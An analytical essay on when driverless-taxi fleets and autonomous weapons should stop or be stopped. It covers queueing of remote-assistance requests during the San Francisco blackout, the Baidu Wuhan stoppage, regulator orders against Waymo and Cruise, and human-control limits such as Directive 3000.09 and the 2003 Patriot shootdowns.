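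The rule for remote driving can reduce coverage in the same way. Suppose a vehicle can complete 600 of every 1,000 requested journeys by itself and could complete another 250 with a remote driver's help. If it can stop safely by itself on only 100 of those 250, coverage is 70% instead of 85%.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often vehicles stop. A car that makes an unplanned stop every 20,000 km would stop on a one-kilometre bridge once in 20,000 crossings. If each stop lasts half an hour and carries the 0.3% risk from the earlier example, another vehicle would hit a stopped car about once in 6.7 million crossings. Closing the bridge to these cars would do more harm than good if people drove themselves instead and had even one extra crash of similar severity in that many crossings. A car with an early system that stops every 200 km would be hit about once in 67,000 crossings,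 which makes the case for closing the bridge much stronger.

A fixed list of forbidden roads doesn't take account of this difference. If regulators considered where cars stop, how often and for how long, a company could regain access to the bridge by making its cars more reliable or by stationing a recovery truck beside it.

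## When a whole fleet stops at once

A recovery truck or remote assistant can usually help only one stopped car at a time. Cars seldom need help at the same moment, so hundreds of them can share a few trucks and assistants. This works as long as the cars stop for unrelated reasons. If a single event such as a power cut affects them all, the requests arrive together, and a rule that makes each car more cautious can block a city's streets.

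Suppose 800 driverless taxis share 20 remote assistants. Each car needs help about once every two hours, and an assistant takes a minute to handle each request. The cars send about 7 requests a minute, so about 7 assistants are busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 20 are busy at a given moment is about 1 in 40,000. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that 20 assistants are too many.

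### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going.

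According to Waymo's blog post about the outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But their requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

The city's transport authority, SFCTA, counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. Both figures probably count stops rather than separate cars, since Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds. The totals work out to roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some cars may have stopped away from those signals.

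Most of the cars eventually moved without anyone coming to get them, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car manually, and the city's first responders removed at least two. SFCTA says at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reconstructs part of the evening from the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city and monitoring the situation. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie told the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and announced this a little after 7, according to Mission Local (2025). At 8:24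 p.m. Mawakana wrote that all the locations the mayor had reported were clear and apologised that nobody had told him sooner. Lurie also phoned Mawakana, but it is unclear whether he did so before or after the pause.

The surge also slowed the hotline that Waymo runs for first responders, so city staff struggled to report blocked streets to the company. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. They spent nearly three hours on these calls while 911 calls rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company review of city documents.

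### How the queue grows

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can form. The 800 taxis and 20 assistants are the same as before, but now each moving car meets a dark signal every 5 minutes. If 10% of crossings prompt a request, then

requests per minute = 800 / 5 × 0.10 = 16

The assistants can answer 20 a minute, so they keep up, and about 16 cars are waiting at any moment.

If the share rises to 20%, there are 32 requests a minute at first and the assistants fall behind. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 20 requests a minute:

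moving cars / 5 × 0.20 = 20, so moving cars = 500

The other 300 are waiting at junctions, for an average of 15 minutes each (300 / 20). Doubling the number of requests per crossing has left nearly 20 times as many cars waiting. The queue starts to build once the share passes about 12.5%. At 20%, about 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 270 after an hour.

Slower answers have the same effect. If only 10% of crossings prompt a request but each takes two minutes to resolve, the assistants can answer just 10 requests a minute. Again 300 cars end up waiting, this time for half an hour each. Assistants may well need longer in a blackout, because the junctions on their screens are dark and full of traffic.

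The example leaves out that the cars can also block each other. Six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a street at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo. In such a jam, an assistant may have to release one car before another can move. Smith, who said he was speculating, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo later told the city that it had introduced a way of prioritising problems, which fits his suggestion but doesn't confirm it.

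Lost connections may also have contributed. Axios reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so some cars may have been unable to reach an assistant. Waymo has blamed only the number of requests.

### Stopping sooner or asking less often

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. But William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to cross without human approval, according to Mass Transit.

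The timeline supports Koopman. At least two hours passed between Waymo's statement that it was monitoring the situation and the pause, and in the queue example most of the damage is done within one hour. But suspending a service late doesn't clear the streets, because the cars have to cross more dark signals to return to their depots. One widely shared video showed Waymos crowded outside a depot in the Mission District. Parking the cars at the kerb first, as Waymo eventually did with some, avoids part of the problem.

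A company might not have to suspend the whole service. If the example had 520 taxis on the road instead of 800, 500 would still be moving and only about 20 would be waiting. The other 280 only lengthen the queue. Because requests don't arrive evenly, the company would need to withdraw somewhat more than 280, but it could avoid losing many rides by starting with empty cars.

The cost-ratio rule supports Riggs's argument. If a one-minute wait for confirmation does 1 unit of harm and a crash does 1,000, a car should request confirmation whenever it puts the chance of a crash above about 0.1%. If the wait grows to 15 minutes and its harm grows in proportion, the threshold becomes 15 / (15 + 1,000), or about 1.5%. A car that still requests confirmation at 0.1% is then far too cautious. Darkness also makes a junction more dangerous to cross, but this raises the probability of a crash and leaves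 the threshold unchanged.

Waymo set its confirmation rule during its early deployment, when requests were little burden. After the blackout, it said it was adapting the rule to its current scale. Its main fix follows Riggs. In March 2026 Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told city supervisors that the company can now notify the fleet of a regional outage, so cars that then meet dark signals don't need to contact remote assistance, according to Wang. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and says it now keeps a line open to the city during large events.

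This removes one cause of a mass stoppage, if Waymo recognises the outage and its message reaches the cars. In an earthquake, the cars might face blocked roads, dark traffic lights and no mobile network. Koopman said regulators should demand proof that a company can handle that scenario, according to Cyprus Mail. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

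Both also call for extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. The queue example shows why size matters even when staffing grows in proportion to the fleet. A fleet of 80 cars with two assistants would have the same 15-minute wait at a 20% request rate, but only 30 cars would be standing at junctions. Police could probably work around 30 stopped cars, but not 300.

Hiring enough assistants for the worst case would be expensive. In the example, 40 assistants could handle the 20% rate, with about 31 cars waiting at a time, but more than 30 of the assistants would be idle on an ordinary day. If every crossing prompted a request, the company would need more than 100 assistants. Having cars request help less often or taking some of them off the road is cheaper, but both depend on someone noticing early that the requests have a shared cause.

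### What Waymo would not disclose

Regulators need figures to set conditions like these. In January 2026 Waymo declined to tell the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless taxi services, how many cars had stalled or when. It said the information was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

The number of stoppages became public at the city's hearing in March. But according to SFCTA, the company still wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

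The staffing ratio may well be commercially sensitive, since competitors could use it to estimate Waymo's costs. But without it, outsiders cannot work out how many requests it takes before a queue forms. A regulator could avoid the dispute by requiring a drill and publishing only the result, such as the longest wait when a fifth of the fleet sends requests for help within five minutes. California's new 30-second rule for calls from first responders covers the hotline but not requests from the cars.

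### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service began stopping on roads in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on a Tuesday, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer estimated that 100 or more had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Other estimates range from 80 to 200. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped.

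Some cars stopped on ring roads and other fast routes, and there were several rear-end collisions, though the police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare get out into the traffic, and a few stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

Passengers in Wuhan found it as hard to get help as those in San Francisco. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), one passenger saw a message on his screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. When he pressed the emergency button, he got through within seconds to an agent, who blamed a network fault and told him he could leave the car. Another passenger said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he rang the helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

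The police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding. Baidu had published no cause by early September 2026, but there are two unofficial explanations. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (July 2026) states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a stop in their lanes, but it gives no source for this. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường* cites an unnamed source who said Baidu engineers had stopped the cars to collect data.

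Either explanation would account for many cars stopping together, but not for why most of the fleet was apparently unaffected. The agent's remark about a network fault favours the first, although agents may have been told to say that.

If the Wuhan cars did lose their connection, the weakness was different from the one in San Francisco, because extra assistants couldn't have helped cars that couldn't reach them. A rule to stop when the connection fails can be reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous for dozens on a ring road. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car's own system to respond sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, without leaving the problem to remote staff.

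The stoppage prevented far more rides than it interrupted. Apollo Go suspended all rides in Wuhan the next day and resumed only in August, in a few outer districts, while national regulators froze new permits. FintecDaily puts the service's peak at 20 rides per car per day. At that rate, 1,000 cars would have given about 2.4 million rides over the four months.

### Stopping before the storm

A company can avoid a mass stoppage by keeping its cars off the road before the conditions that would stop them all arrive. Waymo only partly did this in the storm of 18 November 2026. It cut the number of cars in service beforehand but kept the rest running until about 11 a.m., when, according to the Los Angeles Times, stalled taxis forced it to halt service. CBS News reported a disabled taxi on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard that morning.

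At least five cars got stuck, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, sat in one at a flooded junction for half an hour while other drivers honked, until Waymo's staff remotely moved it to the right-hand lane. Five is far fewer than the blackout's 1,600 stoppages. The smaller fleet may partly explain the difference, but floods also affect only some streets, while the blackout darkened signals across whole districts.

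On 23 November, Waymo halted the service in advance, based on a forecast. The company said it was helping to keep roads clear for emergency crews, and it planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved. Stopping this early carries a high risk of a false trip. By that Monday, forecasters expected only moderate rain, with gusts of 30 to 40 mph, though they still expected exceptionally high tides, according to World Journal.

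Whether an early stop is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the forecast is. Suppose a company can halt its fleet the night before a possible storm or wait until the first street floods. Halting early loses 12,000 rides whether or not the storm comes, including 2,000 before it is due. If the company waits and the storm comes, it loses only the other 10,000 rides, but 50 cars get stuck. If the storm doesn't come, waiting loses no rides.

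| Chance of the storm | Extra rides lost by stopping early | Stuck cars avoided, on average | Rides lost per stuck car avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,000 | 25 | 280 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 45 | 67 |

At 50%, the early halt makes sense only if a stuck car does at least as much harm as 280 lost rides. That estimate seems too high for a car that holds up traffic for a few minutes, but not for one that delays an ambulance. At 90%, the harm needed to justify the early halt is about a quarter as large.

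Running a smaller fleet into the storm, as Waymo did on 18 November, can reduce obstruction by more than it reduces rides, because stuck cars share recovery crews. If one crew frees a car every 10 minutes, the last of 50 stuck cars waits more than eight hours, and the cars block the road for a combined total of about 210 hours. If the company halves the fleet and 25 cars get stuck, it gives up half its rides, but the total falls by about three quarters, to about 54 hours.

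## When a regulator stops the service

A company that halts its own taxis before a storm can send them out again whenever it judges the roads safe, but it can't lift a public authority's order. California and China have made very different choices about which hazard information prompts such an order, how long the authority takes to act, what the order covers, and what must happen before service can resume.

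### Waymo's first freeway pause

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

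An internal safety committee took the cars off freeways the next day. Riders could still cross town but could no longer take a freeway to the airport, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026).

Waymo controlled this trigger throughout. It reviewed its own incidents, acted within a day and decided to restart only after finding and fixing the root causes. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The new software detects construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a zone.

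Waymo told NHTSA in an amended report that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. It did not reopen freeway rides to the public until 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

### California's order of 11 November 2026

On 5 November, three of Waymo's cars entered a stretch of US 101 near Burlingame that was closed for roadworks. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

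The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. It covers driverless testing as well as rides, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Department spokesman Jonathan Groveman called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

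Waymo's next recall report revealed more incidents. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company narrowed its operational limits to keep cars away from such lanes, but three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. The company's narrower limit had therefore failed before the state imposed a broader one. Groveman did not mention these three incidents, so it is unclear whether the DMV knew about them.

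Waymo says none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The possible harm is also severe. About 850 people died in crashes in American work zones in 2024, and about a fifth of them were workers or pedestrians, according to federal figures in La Nación's *El DMV de California prohíbe vehículos sin conductor en las autopistas* (2026). By acting on near misses, the DMV accepted a higher chance of a false trip rather than wait for a death.

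### Why Waymo left freeways everywhere

California's order has no force in Arizona, Texas or Florida, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance there, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

There are other likely reasons. The cars share software, so a weakness that California considers an imminent hazard probably exists in Phoenix too. If a Waymo had then hit a road worker there, the company would have struggled to explain in court why it had kept operating. On 19 November it also filed a new federal recall of all 4,488 of its vehicles over a problem with closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November it had no fix, and the interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

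Most of Waymo's service continued after California banned it from freeways. The company says it still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The ban affects people travelling to airports or between cities. Before Waymo had freeway access, some trips along the peninsula south of San Francisco took more than 45 minutes or an hour, according to La Nación.

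Availability has been poor for those riders. The public in Phoenix could use freeway rides on at most 111 of the 196 days from 19 May to 30 November, or about 57%. Many people had access on fewer days because Waymo reopened the option gradually and asked riders to apply for it in the app.

### What Waymo must show to return

The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the freeway restriction stays until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions". Its cars must be able to detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not published a pass mark or a date.

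The department has good reason to ask for results and not just a description of new software. Groveman pointed out that November's incidents happened despite "a prior restriction and corrective actions" after the May incidents. (The recall reports mention only Waymo's own restriction, so it isn't clear whether the DMV had also imposed one.) Waymo has a similar problem with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is now investigating whether that fix failed.

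Results are hard to produce, however, while the cars are off the freeway. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If Waymo's whole fleet returned with a fix that did nothing, the chance of a fortnight without an incident would be

e^(−14 / 4.6) ≈ 5%

Two weeks without an incident would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the fix worked. This assumes that incidents happen independently, which isn't quite true, since three cars entered the same closure on 5 November. But Waymo can't send out its whole fleet. It plans to keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026). If its test cars cover 2% of the fleet's former freeway mileage, collecting the same evidence would take 700 days, or nearly two years.

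Waymo could shorten this period by sending test cars to roadworks on purpose. If they encountered 50 times as many closures per mile as an ordinary taxi does, two weeks would again be enough. A regulator that bans a service therefore has to allow some way of testing it, or the company cannot collect the evidence needed to lift the ban.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Three years earlier, the DMV stopped Cruise's entire driverless service. On 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, it suspended the company's permits for driverless rides and driverless testing. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise had agreed.

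The DMV said it suspended Cruise mainly because the cars were unsafe for public use and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise staff met its officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

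Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, because they were relying on the video to show it. The firm found no proof that they had set out to deceive the DMV, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

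A regulator usually depends on the company for safety data. If it has reason to think the data is wrong, it can't tell how far the hazard extends, so a broad order is safer. This may be why Cruise lost its whole driverless service while Waymo lost only freeways. The DMV hasn't publicly accused Waymo of hiding anything, and Waymo's filings list incidents that the DMV did not cite. But the DMV's power to impose partial restrictions on a permit comes from rules it adopted in 2026, so the law may explain the difference as much as trust does.

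Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other city two days after the suspension. In 2024 it began driving again in a few places with people at the wheel, but it never regained its California permits for driverless cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

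The suspension was not the only reason Cruise's business ended, since California had no power over its cars in Texas or Arizona. But it came just as Cruise was expanding, and the company spent the next 13 months rebuilding while Waymo added riders. Even a temporary suspension can end a business if it loses money every month while it waits to resume service.

### China's freeze on new permits

China's regulators went further and restricted companies that had done nothing wrong. After Baidu's taxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, three government agencies called in officials from cities with driverless taxis and told them to review their local services. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to The Straits Times, so companies could not add cars to their fleets, start test projects or enter new cities. Nobody knew how long the freeze would last.

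Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Pony AI said its preparations for two new cities were on schedule, so the freeze may have delayed it less than the terms suggest. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended separately.

Regulators later lifted the freeze. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and by 23 July some cities had begun issuing permits again, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. These reports rely on unnamed sources because the ministries did not answer questions about the freeze or its end.

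Wuhan's restart was slower. From early July residents saw Baidu's taxis on the streets, some with safety drivers. ifeng reported that people could book them in three districts by 3 August. In one of these, Caidian, users waited a long time without any car accepting their orders, according to FintecDaily. A city transport official had promised in April to publish the findings of the investigation. Without them, outsiders can't check what Baidu had to change before it restarted.

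### The three orders compared

| | Waymo, November 2026 | Cruise, October 2023 | China, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Repeated entry into closed lanes, and an attempt to pass police | A serious injury, and doubts about what the company had disclosed | More than 100 taxis stalled at once |
| Delay | 6 days from the Burlingame incident | 22 days from the crash | Less than a month from the stoppage |
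| Scope | One company's driverless cars on one state's freeways | One company's driverless cars on all of one state's roads | Every company's new cars, tests and cities; existing services could continue |
| Restart condition | Show the DMV that the corrections work | Complete steps that the DMV set, to its satisfaction | None published; permits resumed after a safety review |

The length of the delay depends on the start date used. California acted against Waymo 177 days after the first Bay Area incursions in May, although the company had kept public riders off freeways for 71 of those days.

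### Narrow orders and broad ones

Waymo's case supports the argument that narrow orders preserve service. But a narrow order works only if it applies where the hazard occurs, and cars also encounter roadworks and police officers off freeways. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall for cars that failed to follow an officer's hand signals at intersections. That recall followed a collision on 8 May, and the company had already installed the fix.

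Speed is the best reason for setting the limit at freeways. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph, so the same mistake is far more dangerous to a road worker. But taxis that avoid freeways spend more time among pedestrians and cyclists, so the order may shift some risk to those people.

The narrowest of the three orders came soonest, so these cases don't support the argument that broad orders are faster. Supporters of broad orders reason that an authority can stop everything without first finding out which part is faulty. But an authority can also act quickly without acting broadly. If Waymo had stopped its whole service from 5 November until the 11th, it would have prevented the encounter with the Highway Patrol and the three incursions of 9 November, but lost about 430,000 rides (half a million a week for six days). Stopping only its freeway service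 on 5 November would have prevented the same four events and kept most of the rides.

According to the deterrence argument, companies take more care when they have more to lose. That may hold for a broad order against the company at fault, such as the one against Cruise. A freeze on a whole industry deters each company less, because a company can be penalized however careful it is. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5% chance a year of causing an incident that leads to a freeze. If one of them halves its own risk, the chance of a freeze that year falls only from about 40% to 39%.

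| Who is frozen | Its yearly chance of a freeze before | After halving its own risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company at fault | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points |
| All ten companies | 40.1% | 38.6% | 1.6 points |

Under the shared freeze, the company faces eight times the risk and gets about a third less benefit from its own safety work. But it gains a reason to press its rivals to be careful and to warn them about faults it has found.

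An industry-wide order makes more sense when fleets share the hazard, for example if they all rely on a similar cloud connection. California's order has the opposite weakness, because it required only Waymo to prove that its vehicles can handle closed lanes. While Waymo left the freeways, the truck developer Aurora was planning to have 200 more driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Aurora's trucks may handle roadworks well, but the order doesn't require Aurora to show that they do.

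### Restart conditions without a date

An open-ended condition avoids the risk that a fixed date will lift a ban too early or too late. A 90-day ban would end on day 90 even if the cars still drove between cones, and it would keep them off the freeway until then even if Waymo had fixed the problem in a month.

The condition can also cover failures that nobody has thought of yet. Waymo's cars missed closure signs on ramps in April, drove between cones in May and tried to pass a police block in November. If officials had written a test in June based on the spring's incidents, it would probably have included signs and cones but no police block.

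The disadvantage is that riders and the company can't plan. A commuter doesn't know whether to buy a car, and the company doesn't know whether to keep paying for idle vehicles and staff. The company also can't tell how much evidence is enough, so it may apply too early and fail, or keep testing for months longer than necessary.

A regulator could leave the date open and still publish a minimum standard, such as requiring test cars to encounter 300 lane closures in a row without entering one. By the rule of thumb used for crash-free miles, this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. The regulator could also promise to answer an application within 30 days, which would limit its own part of the delay.

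If the test is published, developers may tune the software to the kinds of closure it lists, and officials under pressure may treat a pass as a right to return. The DMV could reduce both risks by choosing the test sites itself, keeping them secret and reserving the power to refuse if a new kind of failure appears. Even after a pass, a large fleet could still enter many closures. If it met 1,000 a week and entered 1 in 100 of them, it would have ten incursions a week, more than Waymo reported in all of October. The minimum number of closures in the test should therefore rise with the size of the fleet the company wants to return to the freeway, and a company that has passed only a smaller test could return with fewer cars.

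## Limits on autonomous weapons and their military value

A weapon's shutdown trigger is whatever calls off an attack. A false trip calls off an attack on a hostile target, and a missed trip lets an attack go ahead against a friendly aircraft or a civilian. Both kinds of error can kill. While a driverless taxi that stops for no reason loses a fare, an air defence battery that holds its fire for no reason may let a missile through to a crowded base.

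### What the limits restrict

According to a definition quoted by the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, the US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. Such a weapon need not use AI, and a drone whose pilot chooses every target by radio isn't autonomous. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

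Limits restore some of that knowledge. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed restricting what types of target autonomous weapons may attack, where and for how long they may be used, and in what situations, for example only in places without civilians. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapons and deactivate them in time. It would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and it repeated that position in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

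An invented example shows what limits on area and duration achieve. Suppose that, in each hour, one civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a target appears in every 100 square kilometres:

expected mistakes = 0.01 × area in km² × hours

A weapon that searches 50 km² for four hours would find two such vehicles on average. One that searches 5 km² for half an hour would find one in every 40 missions. The tighter limit barely reduces the chance of finding the enemy's launcher if the commander knows roughly where it is. If the launcher could be anywhere, the limit reduces that chance about as much as it reduces the chance of a mistake.

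Requiring human approval and allowing deactivation have opposite results when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or out of contact, a weapon that needs approval won't attack, but one that the operator can only switch off will still attack.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no general maximum area or duration. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

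The directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can be a decision to attack a single target or to activate a weapon for an hour, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

Its strongest check is a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets.

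It is unclear how often the review has restrained anything. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and in 2023 a defence official declined to discuss individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The 2023 revision mainly clarified the process, and experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

Monitoring after deployment also looks uneven. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including weapons. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample.

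In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by late November.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system can launch missiles on its crew's command or, in automatic mode, without it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. An American F-16 later fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto it, and on 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

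British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Human approval added little protection. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and lacked the communications equipment to check what they saw against the wider air picture. The Tornado's electronic identification was also probably not working.

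The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also criticised the identification equipment and called for more operator involvement and control.

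Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were about one for every 20,000 friendly flights. It also engaged nine missiles, so two of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. As with other rare hazards, there were so few real threats that even a low error rate per flight made a sizable share of its engagements wrong.

Commanders restricted the system after the Tornado was lost. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how one unit kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire immediately. On 2 April its operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, probably a false track caused by interference. The unit was then ordered to bring its launchers to ready status. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once, and the missiles hit the F/A-18.

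On this account, keeping the launchers on standby reduced readiness without adding a real decision about whether to fire. A crew with its launchers on standby must use part of a missile's short flight time to make them ready, and in this case the order to prepare also worked as an order to fire. Keeping the launchers ready but requiring a separate command for each shot would also have taken some time, but it would have given someone the chance to question the track.

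### The armed robots that apparently never fired

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were small tracked vehicles with machine guns. Soldiers aimed and fired the guns by remote control, so the robots weren't autonomous weapons. No report confirms that any of them fired in combat.

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army executive in charge of ground-force programmes, told a conference that a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to. As the story spread, people claimed that robots had turned their guns on American soldiers and that the Army had pulled the robots out of Iraq. *Popular Mechanics*, which had reported Fahey's remarks, later published a correction based on the manufacturer's account. The unintended movements had happened during testing before the deployment, from causes such as a loose wire, and the robots were still in Iraq.

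The reason the robots went unused is less well documented than the movements. According to the magazine, the Army kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a mobile robot has little advantage over a machine gun on a tripod. Fahey said one bad accident could set the technology back by 10 or 20 years. His caution is a plausible explanation for the restriction, but it doesn't prove that the testing faults caused it. The robots remained available, but the limits on their use removed most of their military value.

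### When the radio link fails

A weapon that needs human approval must be connected to the person who approves the attack. If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that must wait for approval has to give up the attack, however good its sensors are.

This matters in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a major cause.

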